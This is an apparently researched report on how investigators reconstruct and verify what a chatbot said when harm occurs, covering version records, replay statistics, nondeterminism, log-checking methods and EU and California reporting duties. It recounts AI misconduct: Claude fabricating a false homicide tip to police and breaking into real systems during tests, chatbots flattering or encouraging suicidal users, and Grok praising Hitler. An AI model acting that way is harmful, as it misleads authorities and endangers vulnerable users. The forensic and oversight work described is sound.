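If a company didn't save the context of a reply, an investigator may still be able to reconstruct it from dated records of the model versions, system prompts, memory features, experiments and safety settings in use. These records need to identify the exact model version, not just its public name. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name.

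In an invented case, Nadia talks with a chatbot from March to May, in what appears on her screen as a single continuous chat.

| Dates | Model | System prompt | Memory | Self-harm filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 March | A | 1 | Saved facts | Standard |
| 18 March–1 April | A | 2 | Saved facts | Standard |
| 2–9 April | B, in a test on 5% of users | 2 | Saved facts | Standard |
| 10–21 April | A | 2 | Saved facts | Standard |
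| 22–27 April | B, now released to everyone | 2 | Saved facts | Standard |
| 28 April–19 May | A, after a rollback | 3 | Saved facts | Standard |
| 20–31 May | A | 3 | All past chats | Stricter |

Nadia's chat spanned seven periods and five configurations. Suppose the most harmful reply came on 5 April. The company's public release notes would date model B to 22 April, so an outsider would test model A, find nothing alarming, and conclude that the reply was a fluke. Only the record of which accounts were in the experiment would show that model B wrote the reply.

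A conversation's date alone may not show which model was used, even during a public release. GPT-4o's April update took two days to reach users and another day to remove, so two people chatting on the same Monday evening could have been using different models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose version attestation, which would identify the model that wrote a given reply.

A rollback also leaves the old replies in place. On 28 April, Nadia's chat still contained everything model B had written, and model A's context included as much of it as would fit. Model A might continue in the same flattering tone, though it would not have started that way. From 20 May, the new memory feature could also bring model B's words into other chats. Someone investigating a reply from late May would have to look at a model the company had withdrawn weeks earlier.

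Full contexts take up a lot of space. If Nadia received 3,000 replies and each context held 8,000 tokens, or about 32 kilobytes of text, the company would have to store 96 megabytes for her alone. It could instead store about 100 bytes of version numbers with each reply, or 0.3 megabytes in total, and keep one copy of each version of the prompts, memory entries and search results that the numbers refer to.

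Version numbers could still have misled investigators in a case like Grok's in July, since the log might have listed the correct system prompt while other code was adding lines to it. A company could guard against this by storing a hash of the finished context with each reply. An investigator who rebuilt the context could hash it again, and a mismatch would show that something was missing, but not what.

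Few companies publish even part of this history. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as of November 2025. Anthropic published Claude's prompts and logged the changes, and xAI regularly released Grok's. By April 2026, Willison considered Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat service, with an archive going back to July 2024. The institute notes that Anthropic's archive doesn't cover other companies' products built on Claude and leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools.

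Outsiders sometimes ask a chatbot for its prompt. But when a user appeared to have extracted instructions from Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary version's prompt by searching the web.

The history should include safety settings because they can explain why an alert is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped a safety classifier from blocking or logging messages. About 50,000 contractors had this access between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone who later searched for alerts from those chats would have found none, whatever the contractors had typed. If the same thing happened on a companion service, a lawyer could wrongly conclude that a classifier had checked a teenager's messages and found no risk.

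### Searching old logs for an unnoticed incident

Most investigations start with a known harm, but a company may also have to search for harms that nobody has reported. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model came up with tasks and carried them out on random web pages, one of which had a police tip form.

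According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions." The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description," although the page contained no description.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its review two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the company told the police.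 The police had the tip the whole time, but a filter flagged it as spam and no detective followed it up.

Anthropic keeps chats that users delete for up to 30 days. If it had also deleted its test logs after 30 days, the record would have been gone by 17 August. The police would then have had only an anonymous false tip and no way to tell that an AI had written it.

Anthropic's earlier searches show how easily a company can miss incidents in its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Its AI-assisted search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In those transcripts they found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

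Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The search either did not cover the test that produced the tip or did not treat a false witness statement as comparable to a break-in. That is understandable, but it means a reassuring result applies only to the kinds of harm the searchers had in mind.

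OpenAI could in principle run a similar search for people harmed by the April 2025 update, if its logs record which replies that version wrote. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and neither of OpenAI's posts estimates how many of them acted on bad advice or became more distressed. Chats that users deleted that spring might be gone, except those that Judge Wang's order preserved.

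### How far to trust the company's account

Outsiders could check some details in each case, but seldom the ones that would settle the cause.

| Case | What outsiders could check | What they had to take from the company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Whether replies in users' saved chats changed on the dates OpenAI gave | Reward signals, test results, testers' warnings |
| Grok, May 2025 | Grok's public replies and their times | Who changed the prompt, and how they avoided review |
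| Grok, July 2025 | Saved copies of replies and the posts they answered; the published prompts | The added instructions and the ablations |
| Claude, July 2026 | The tip and its date, in police records | The test's instructions, and when Anthropic found the tip |

Even the public evidence about Grok didn't last, because xAI removed the offensive posts. The company had good reason to take down praise of Hitler, but anyone who then wanted to check whether Grok had been echoing users needed copies saved before the removal.

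A company knows its own systems better than anyone else, but it also has an interest in finding a narrow cause that it has already fixed. xAI's explanations fit this pattern. It blamed an unauthorised change and a piece of old code, which both suggest an accident, and each statement came with a list of repairs. Both explanations may well be accurate. But three similar incidents in six months suggest a wider problem with how xAI controlled Grok's instructions, which neither explanation addresses.

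Statements that hurt the company are easier to believe. OpenAI had no need to reveal that its testers had sensed a problem, and a plaintiff could quote that admission in court. Anthropic disclosed that its first search had missed an incident. It also withdrew one claim from its July explanation, that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It admitted relying too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Brooks had similarly relied on ChatGPT's reports about itself. But such admissions don't show what a company left out, and lawyers may advise against making them once a death is involved.

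The company also decides which incidents to describe and how serious they were. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", and it did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Readers can check that judgement for the false tip only because the Philadelphia police spoke publicly. The impact was small partly by luck, since a detective might have spent days on the tip if it had reached an inbox.

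Anthropic's agreement with METR is a partial solution. METR may examine transcripts from beyond the period of the break-ins and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information with it. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. Anthropic chose the investigator and negotiated the terms, so METR is less independent than a regulator with legal powers would be. Still, the arrangement was useful before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing the transcripts for METR.

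## Running the model again: what a replay can and cannot prove

To find out which instructions had led Grok to praise Hitler, xAI ran the chatbot again with parts of its input removed. An investigator can do something similar with a private conversation by replaying it, which means giving the model the recorded context of an old reply and looking at what it writes this time.

A complete, unaltered log establishes what the chatbot said. Replays can't establish that or disprove the log, but they can estimate how likely the chatbot was to say it. If the model encourages a suicidal user to end their life in nine out of ten runs, ordinary testing should have caught the fault before release. If it does so once in 10,000 runs, the company could more easily have missed it, although a service with millions of users would still send many such replies.

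The investigator shouldn't expect to see the original words again. Suppose the model gave each token in a 300-token reply a probability of 70%. The chance of getting the same reply again is 0.7³⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁶. So the investigator has to count replies that meet a definition, such as "encourages the user to carry out a plan", and should write the definition before running the model.

### Temperature and the odds of a word

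Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. As Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature, T, and then turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(score(i) / T) / sum of exp(score(j) / T) over all candidates j

In an invented example, a user writes that he wants to be with his dead brother tonight. The chatbot's reply so far is "I think you should", and only three words can come next.

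| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 3 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| "wait" | 2 | 11.9% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| "go" | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The model and the context are the same in all three columns, but "go" is about 56 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5. An investigator who replays the conversation at the wrong temperature will therefore get the wrong rate. Other settings matter too. For example, top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring candidates, so "go" could never appear with k set to 2.

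### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the candidate with the highest score instead of choosing at random. The same context should then give the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

The reason is that computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

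A chatbot service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the scores of the candidate words for one user's reply. If two words are almost tied, a tiny change can swap them, and everything after that point may differ. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations behind a reply give identical results when the whole batch is identical. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given, which was that the chips' parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

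To measure the effect, the lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

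The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds on ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

A company is unlikely to have recorded how many other requests its servers were handling when Mara sent message 400. Unless a reproducible mode was on at the time, nobody can count on exactly recreating the reply she received, even at temperature zero. Rounding matters much less for estimating a rate, because it barely changes most of the probabilities.

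Temperature zero is the wrong setting for estimating how often a model gives a particular reply. In the example above, the model would always produce "stay" at temperature zero, but a user at a temperature of 1 would get "go" 3.5% of the time. A company that ran 500 tests at temperature zero and found nothing harmful may have read nearly the same reply 500 times.

### Reproducible output in practice

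The fix soon appeared in open-source software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a reproducible mode for SGLang, a program that runs open models on servers. The mode also works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. In 50 trials of one test, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the reproducible mode produced only one. The average slowdown was about 34%.

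A rival program, vLLM, has a similar mode, which was still in beta in November 2026. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the chips the mode supports and the models its developers have tested, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V3. Even with such a mode, a different chip or software version may change the results, so an investigator who wants an exact match has to use the same chip and software version as the original run.

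Commercial services promise less. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes its seed as a "best effort". Microsoft warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable, even with a seed. Cohere says that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. OpenAI used to offer developers a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that let them notice changes on its servers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both as deprecated, so developers can't rely on them in future.

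Anthropic has restricted some of the settings a replay needs. According to Real Python, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0. A replay can also lose "thinking" blocks, the reasoning a model writes before its reply. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* explain that blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If any other account sends one, Anthropic's software drops it before the model receives it, and the request still succeeds. An outside expert could therefore replay a conversation from her own account, get a plausible answer, and not notice that part of the original context was missing.

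She may also have trouble testing an altered history. Some newer Claude models, such as Fable 5.2, return an error if a developer changes an earlier message and then sends back thinking from a later turn. The company that runs a model can get around these obstacles far more easily than an outsider.

### How many replays are enough

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn. An expert who runs it 500 times has about a 37% chance of finding no harmful replies (0.998⁵⁰⁰), so finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe. A user who receives 3,000 replies from the same model will get six harmful ones on average and has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰⁰).

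If n runs produce no hits, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. The table applies the rule to a user who receives 3,000 replies.

| Replays with no harmful reply | Highest plausible rate | Harmful replies in 3,000, at that rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90 | Almost 100% |
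| 500 | 0.6% | 18 | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 175,000 | 0.0017% | 0.05 | 5% |

A company that reports 500 clean replays has therefore not ruled out a rate at which a heavy user would get 18 harmful replies. To rule out more than a 5% chance of that user getting even one, it would need about 175,000 clean replays. At 8,000 tokens per context, these would use 1.4 billion tokens of input, which would cost about $5,600 at the price Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Reading the results would take longer, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies would leave people with 8,750 false alarms to check.

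These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that every run has the same chance of a harmful reply. Replays of one context meet both assumptions fairly well if each uses a new seed. Five hundred replays with the same seed provide little more evidence than a single replay.

A real user's 3,000 replies don't fit that assumption nearly as well, because each has a different context and one harmful reply can make another more likely. Suppose one user in 20 gets into the kind of conversation where 4% of replies are harmful, and everyone else gets none. The average rate is still 0.2%, but only about 5% of heavy users will get any harmful replies, and those who do will get about 120 each. Replays from typical conversations would miss the problem, so an investigator should start replays from the victim's own context.

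Replays are more informative when the investigator changes one thing at a time. In Mara's case, an expert could replay message 400 a hundred times with the original context and a hundred times after restoring message 12, about her brother's death. If the chatbot cheered her on in 70 of the first hundred replays and three of the second, the lost message would explain most of the problem. If it cheered her on in 68 of the second hundred, the model itself would be at fault. Whoever labels the replies shouldn't know which context produced them.

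A difference that large is easy to see in 200 replays. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.2% to 0.4%, the expert would need about 12,000 replays of each version. A lawyer who reports that a safety update made "no significant difference" should have to say how many replays the expert ran.

### One turn at a time, or the whole conversation

The more reliable of the two ways to replay a long conversation is to test each turn separately. The investigator gives the model the original history up to that turn and collects its new reply, but leaves that reply out of the history used for later turns. That way, a bad new reply at turn 50 can't affect the test at turn 51.

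Alternatively, the investigator can add each new reply to the history used to generate the next one. The recorded user messages soon stop fitting the chatbot's replies. Suppose the chatbot originally asked "Have you slept?" and the user wrote "Not since Tuesday." If the chatbot asks "Have you talked to your sister?" in the replay, the same answer gives the model false information about his family.

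Small departures also accumulate. If each turn has a 98% chance of staying close to the original conversation, only 13% of runs will still be close to it after 100 turns. Researchers can replace the recorded messages with a second model that plays the user, as in the simulations of delusional users, but then the result also depends on how well that model imitates the real person. A free run can show that a chatbot tends to become more flattering over hundreds of messages, but not what Allan Brooks would have done if ChatGPT had doubted his formula on the first day.

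Replaying each turn separately also has a weakness, because it treats the chatbot's earlier replies as fixed. If 200 flattering messages come before a dangerous one, the model may give a dangerous reply in most replays simply because it is continuing in the same style. A company could then blame the conversation history, even though its own model wrote half of it.

A sensible compromise is to start short free runs at many points in the recorded conversation. If a run has a 98% chance of staying close to the original on each turn, about 90% of runs would still be close after five turns. If runs started in the first week rarely become dangerous but runs started in the third week often do, the investigator can look for what changed in between.

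### Testing a logged reply against the model

The same probabilities can help check the log. If someone altered a reply, or the service used a different model from the one it named, the recorded words may not fit what the named model was likely to write.

The strongest test needs the seed. Many services choose a token by adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each score and picking the token with the highest total. In the three-word example, at a temperature of 1, suppose the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "stay", 0.4 for "wait" and 3.5 for "go". The totals are 3.1, 2.4 and 3.5, so the software picks "go". A log that contains "go" matches the replay, even though the word was unlikely. If the log contains "wait" instead, rounding would rarely explain the mismatch, because the total for "wait" is 1.1 below the total for "go".

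In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested this method on three open models. The verifier runs the model once over the recorded text, without generating the reply again, and checks each token against the one the seed should have produced. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider had followed the stated settings. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell a full-precision model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits. Subtler changes usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

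Karvonen and colleagues were looking for faulty or dishonest services, but their method should also help detect edited transcripts. If 2% of genuine tokens fail to match, and the failures are independent, three failures in a row should occur by chance in only about one in 400 replies of 300 tokens. Such a run could point to where someone, such as the user, replaced a few words of the chatbot's reply. The words after the change may also fail to match, because the model originally wrote them after different text.

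This works only if the company saved the seed with each reply, which takes a few bytes. Without the seed, a verifier can still measure how likely the model was to produce the text. Detecting some faults this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples, and a dishonest provider that substituted another model can defeat a simple version of the test by adjusting that model's temperature.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, improves on the simple version. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. For each reply, the method compares the total with what the claimed model would be expected to produce:

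z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation

A reply with a total of 54 has a z of 3.6 if the expected total is 36 and the standard deviation is 5. An honest service may use an unknown temperature, so the method first finds the temperature at which the average z across all replies is closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

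The researchers tested the method on 26 honest services and on mixtures in which a different model wrote one reply in ten. With 200 replies, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every honest service, and the method detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the mixture in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. Even when that older model wrote a quarter of the replies, the method detected it only 7% of the time.

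That failure matters for investigations because a chatbot company is much more likely to switch between two versions of its own model than to use a rival's. In the invented case of Nadia, whose account was part of a test of model B, the two versions could easily be this similar. A result of "no substitution found" would be poor evidence that model A wrote all the replies. The method also tests 200 replies as a set, so it can't show which model wrote the last one.

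Both methods require the model's weights. Outsiders without them can instead question a running service to find out which model is behind it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, because models have characteristic biases even when asked to choose at random. It cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. A related method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detects a change of model but not a small change of temperature. These tests identify the model running today, so they can't be applied to a conversation from last year, but they can help an expert check that she is replaying it on the right system.

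A signed record would solve a different part of the problem by showing whether anyone had altered the chat log. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the chats in the Garcia and Raine cases rest on ordinary evidence, such as seized devices, and on the assumption that nobody tampered with the platform's logs. In their system, every question and answer carries a hash of the one before it, and both the user and the company sign a summary of the whole account, so neither can change an old message without detection. The system also keeps regenerated replies as separate branches. In a prototype, this added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

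A signature can show that the company endorsed a record, but not that the record is true. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing exchanges with commercial models, acknowledges that its signatures don't prove exactly which weights the service used or rule out a hidden prompt. An investigator would still need to test the recorded text against the model.

Watermarks, statistical patterns that a company adds to its model's word choices, can also link a text to the company whose model wrote it. Anthropic has begun adding them to Claude's output but doesn't intend them as definitive proof, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). United Nations University notes that texts of fewer than 200 tokens are too short for a reliable signal. Most replies in a companion chat are shorter than that.

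### When the model is gone

A direct replay requires access to the original model, which an outside investigator usually loses once the company retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to retired Claude models fail and that Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later, about 14 months after the version's date. A family could therefore sue within the two years that Florida and California generally allow and find that the model is no longer available.

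The most important example so far is GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, while the Raine suit was pending. Developers could still use the model at first, but after so many updates, their version was not necessarily the one that had answered Adam Raine in April 2025. Newer models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Changelog* says developers can use the name "chat-latest" for the current ChatGPT model, and that the company will regularly update which model the name refers to.

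If the original model is unavailable, an expert may test its successor or a similar model, but the rate of harmful replies may be completely different. Even if a newer model passes every replay, the old one may still have been faulty, since the company may have fixed the fault in the meantime.

Keeping the weights would prevent most of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that whoever holds them save a copy, hash it and sign it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't give investigators access to the weights, but it means the models should still exist if a court orders Anthropic to run one.

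Weights take up too little space to justify deleting them. A model with 235 billion parameters needs about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Security is a better reason for caution, because weights are a company's most valuable files and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. A court therefore shouldn't send them to a plaintiff's expert if the company can run the replays itself under supervision. American courts already use similar arrangements for secret source code, which experts may inspect only on a secured computer.

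Along with the weights, the company should archive the serving software, its settings, the safety filters and a note of which chips the model ran on. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that for weeks kept some of the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A replay with the right weights on repaired software would not have reproduced the fault.

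An outside expert also needs some assurance that the company is running the right model. She could compare the hash of the weights with one recorded before the harm. She could also choose several hundred old replies that neither side disputes and check whether the archived model assigns them the probabilities expected if it wrote them. If it doesn't, the later replays prove very little.

A legal hold on a user's chats may not stop a company from deleting the model that produced the replies. A lawyer writing to a company after a death should therefore ask it to keep the model version and its software as well as the messages. The company's engineers should then run the replays while the family's expert watches, and the company should hand over every output, including the harmless ones. Otherwise the company could run the model 5,000 times and report only the 500 runs in which nothing went wrong.

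## Reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York: which chatbot harms count

Most of the evidence in the cases so far came from families, lawsuits, or companies that chose to publish it. A reporting law requires a company to tell an authority about a harm, often within days, whether or not anyone sues. Several such laws now cover AI, but legislators wrote most of them to address other harms.

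An invented case helps to compare the laws. Leo, 41, talks with a general-purpose chatbot for seven months, often about wanting to die. It gives him a crisis line number 40 times, but in the last few weeks it also agrees that nobody would miss him. On 10 February 2027 he deletes the latest chat and kills himself. His sister finds the older chats and writes to the company on 1 March.

If Leo lived in France, the company would probably have to report his death to the European Union within days, provided its model is among the most advanced. If he lived in California or New York, state law would not require it to report his death to anyone.

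### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by their intended use and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period.

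If this rule covered Leo's chatbot, the provider would have to keep a log of his last chat until at least August. Under a 30-day deletion rule like OpenAI's, the chat itself would be deleted by 12 March. The Act requires only a log of events, which need not contain the conversation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A provider could arguably log the time of each reply, the model version and any filter alerts, and still delete what the user and the chatbot wrote.

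Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, shortened to ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system caused it, and can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A company could still quickly withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, but it would have to tell the authorities first.

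None of this would help Leo's family, because a general-purpose or companion chatbot is not normally high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers areas such as education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services, but not companionship or emotional support. It also covers emotion recognition, but only from biometric data, so it might include a chatbot designed to infer sadness from a user's voice but not one that infers it from typed words.

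A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may be selling a medical device, which can also be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. For such devices, Article 73 of the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The company would report a patient's death under the EU's medical device rules, which have similar deadlines. So the duty to report a death could depend on how the company had advertised the chatbot, even if two people had nearly identical conversations before they died.

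The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules on high-risk classification, logging and retention until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the separate chapter that contains Article 73. According to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026.

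Article 73 already formally applies, but no system will be legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for incident reporting, which has the same practical result.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. Companies need the final version because the Act counts incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", and whether a suicide counts would depend largely on what "indirectly" means. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

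### The EU's rules for the largest models

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) does not cover the Article 55 duty. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

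The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory that establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model contributed to a death must report it within ten days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, the limit is 15 days. Companies that haven't signed must still report under Article 55, which sets no fixed deadline.

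If the sister's letter made the company aware, its first report on Leo would be due by 11 March, the day before his deleted chat was set to disappear. The report would describe the harm, the chain of events, the model and the available evidence. The company would send updates at least every four weeks until it had taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the harmful outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. This is the closest any law discussed here comes to requiring the context of a reply. The company must also keep its documentation for at least five years, but if it never logged the context, it can only record that the information is missing.

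A company could dispute when the ten days began. It might argue that a letter from a relative shows only that Leo used the chatbot, and that it became aware of the model's involvement only when an employee read the chats. On that reading, a company could delay its deadline by leaving the letter unopened. Starting the ten days when a credible notice arrives would make more sense, since the company can correct an early report later.

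A company might also argue that one suicide is not a systemic risk. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers, which doesn't describe Leo's chats. Public mental health appears only among the examples signatories should consider when they look for further risks.

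However, the reporting timetable refers to "a death of a person", and the Act's definition of a serious incident also includes a single death. Leo's death therefore probably counts if the company reasonably suspects that its model contributed. Only the AI Office or a court can settle this. The code doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders may not learn how companies interpret the rule.

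The duty also doesn't cover many of the services people use for companionship. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A companion app that trains its own smaller model would normally have no duty to report under Article 55, and an app that runs on a large company's model usually wouldn't either. If the large company has agreed not to store data, it might have no record of Leo's chats. Under the code, signatories should make it easier for users and app makers to report incidents to them, and should check news and police reports. These steps might bring a widely reported death to a company's attention, but probably not Leo's.

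### What the AI Office can demand

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers have no standard way to disclose evidence to outside investigators. The AI Office's new powers partly fill this gap. Under the 2026 amendments, the office alone supervises most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities supervise most of the others. The Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

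The office can order a company to explain its system and give access to it. The office can also inspect premises in the EU, copy records, and order the company to keep any data needed to check whether the company is following the Act, which is similar to a legal hold.

The Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, whether or not the AI system using them is high-risk. Leo's sister could complain to the office, which could investigate under that ban but is not obliged to. If it acted before 12 March, it might save the deleted chat. However, a chatbot that agrees with a despairing man may not be using a manipulative technique in the legal sense.

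The sister might not be able to read what the office collected, either. The European Union allows the office to use this information only for the purposes of the AI Act, which do not include a damages suit. She would have to ask a court for the same records. An order to retain them would still help her, because they would exist when she asked.

### California: fifty deaths, or a count of referrals

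California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
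- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text also counts serious injuries, but all the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or committing an unsupervised cyberattack.

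Leo's death doesn't fit any of these categories. "Loss of control" more naturally describes a model that nobody can direct or shut down, though someone could argue that the company had lost control of a model that encouraged suicide. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have counted as a catastrophe either, because the 35 people killed or hurt were too few.

Even 60 suicides after one faulty update would probably not qualify. A lawyer might be able to argue that the update was a single incident, but the chatbot's behaviour would also have to be on the law's list. That list includes unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It does not include encouraging suicide, which is a separate crime in California.

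Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California Legislature. This shorter deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a message from Leo saying he planned to die that night would not have triggered it.

The public can't use California's public records law to read the reports. Officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries every year. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and none as filed.

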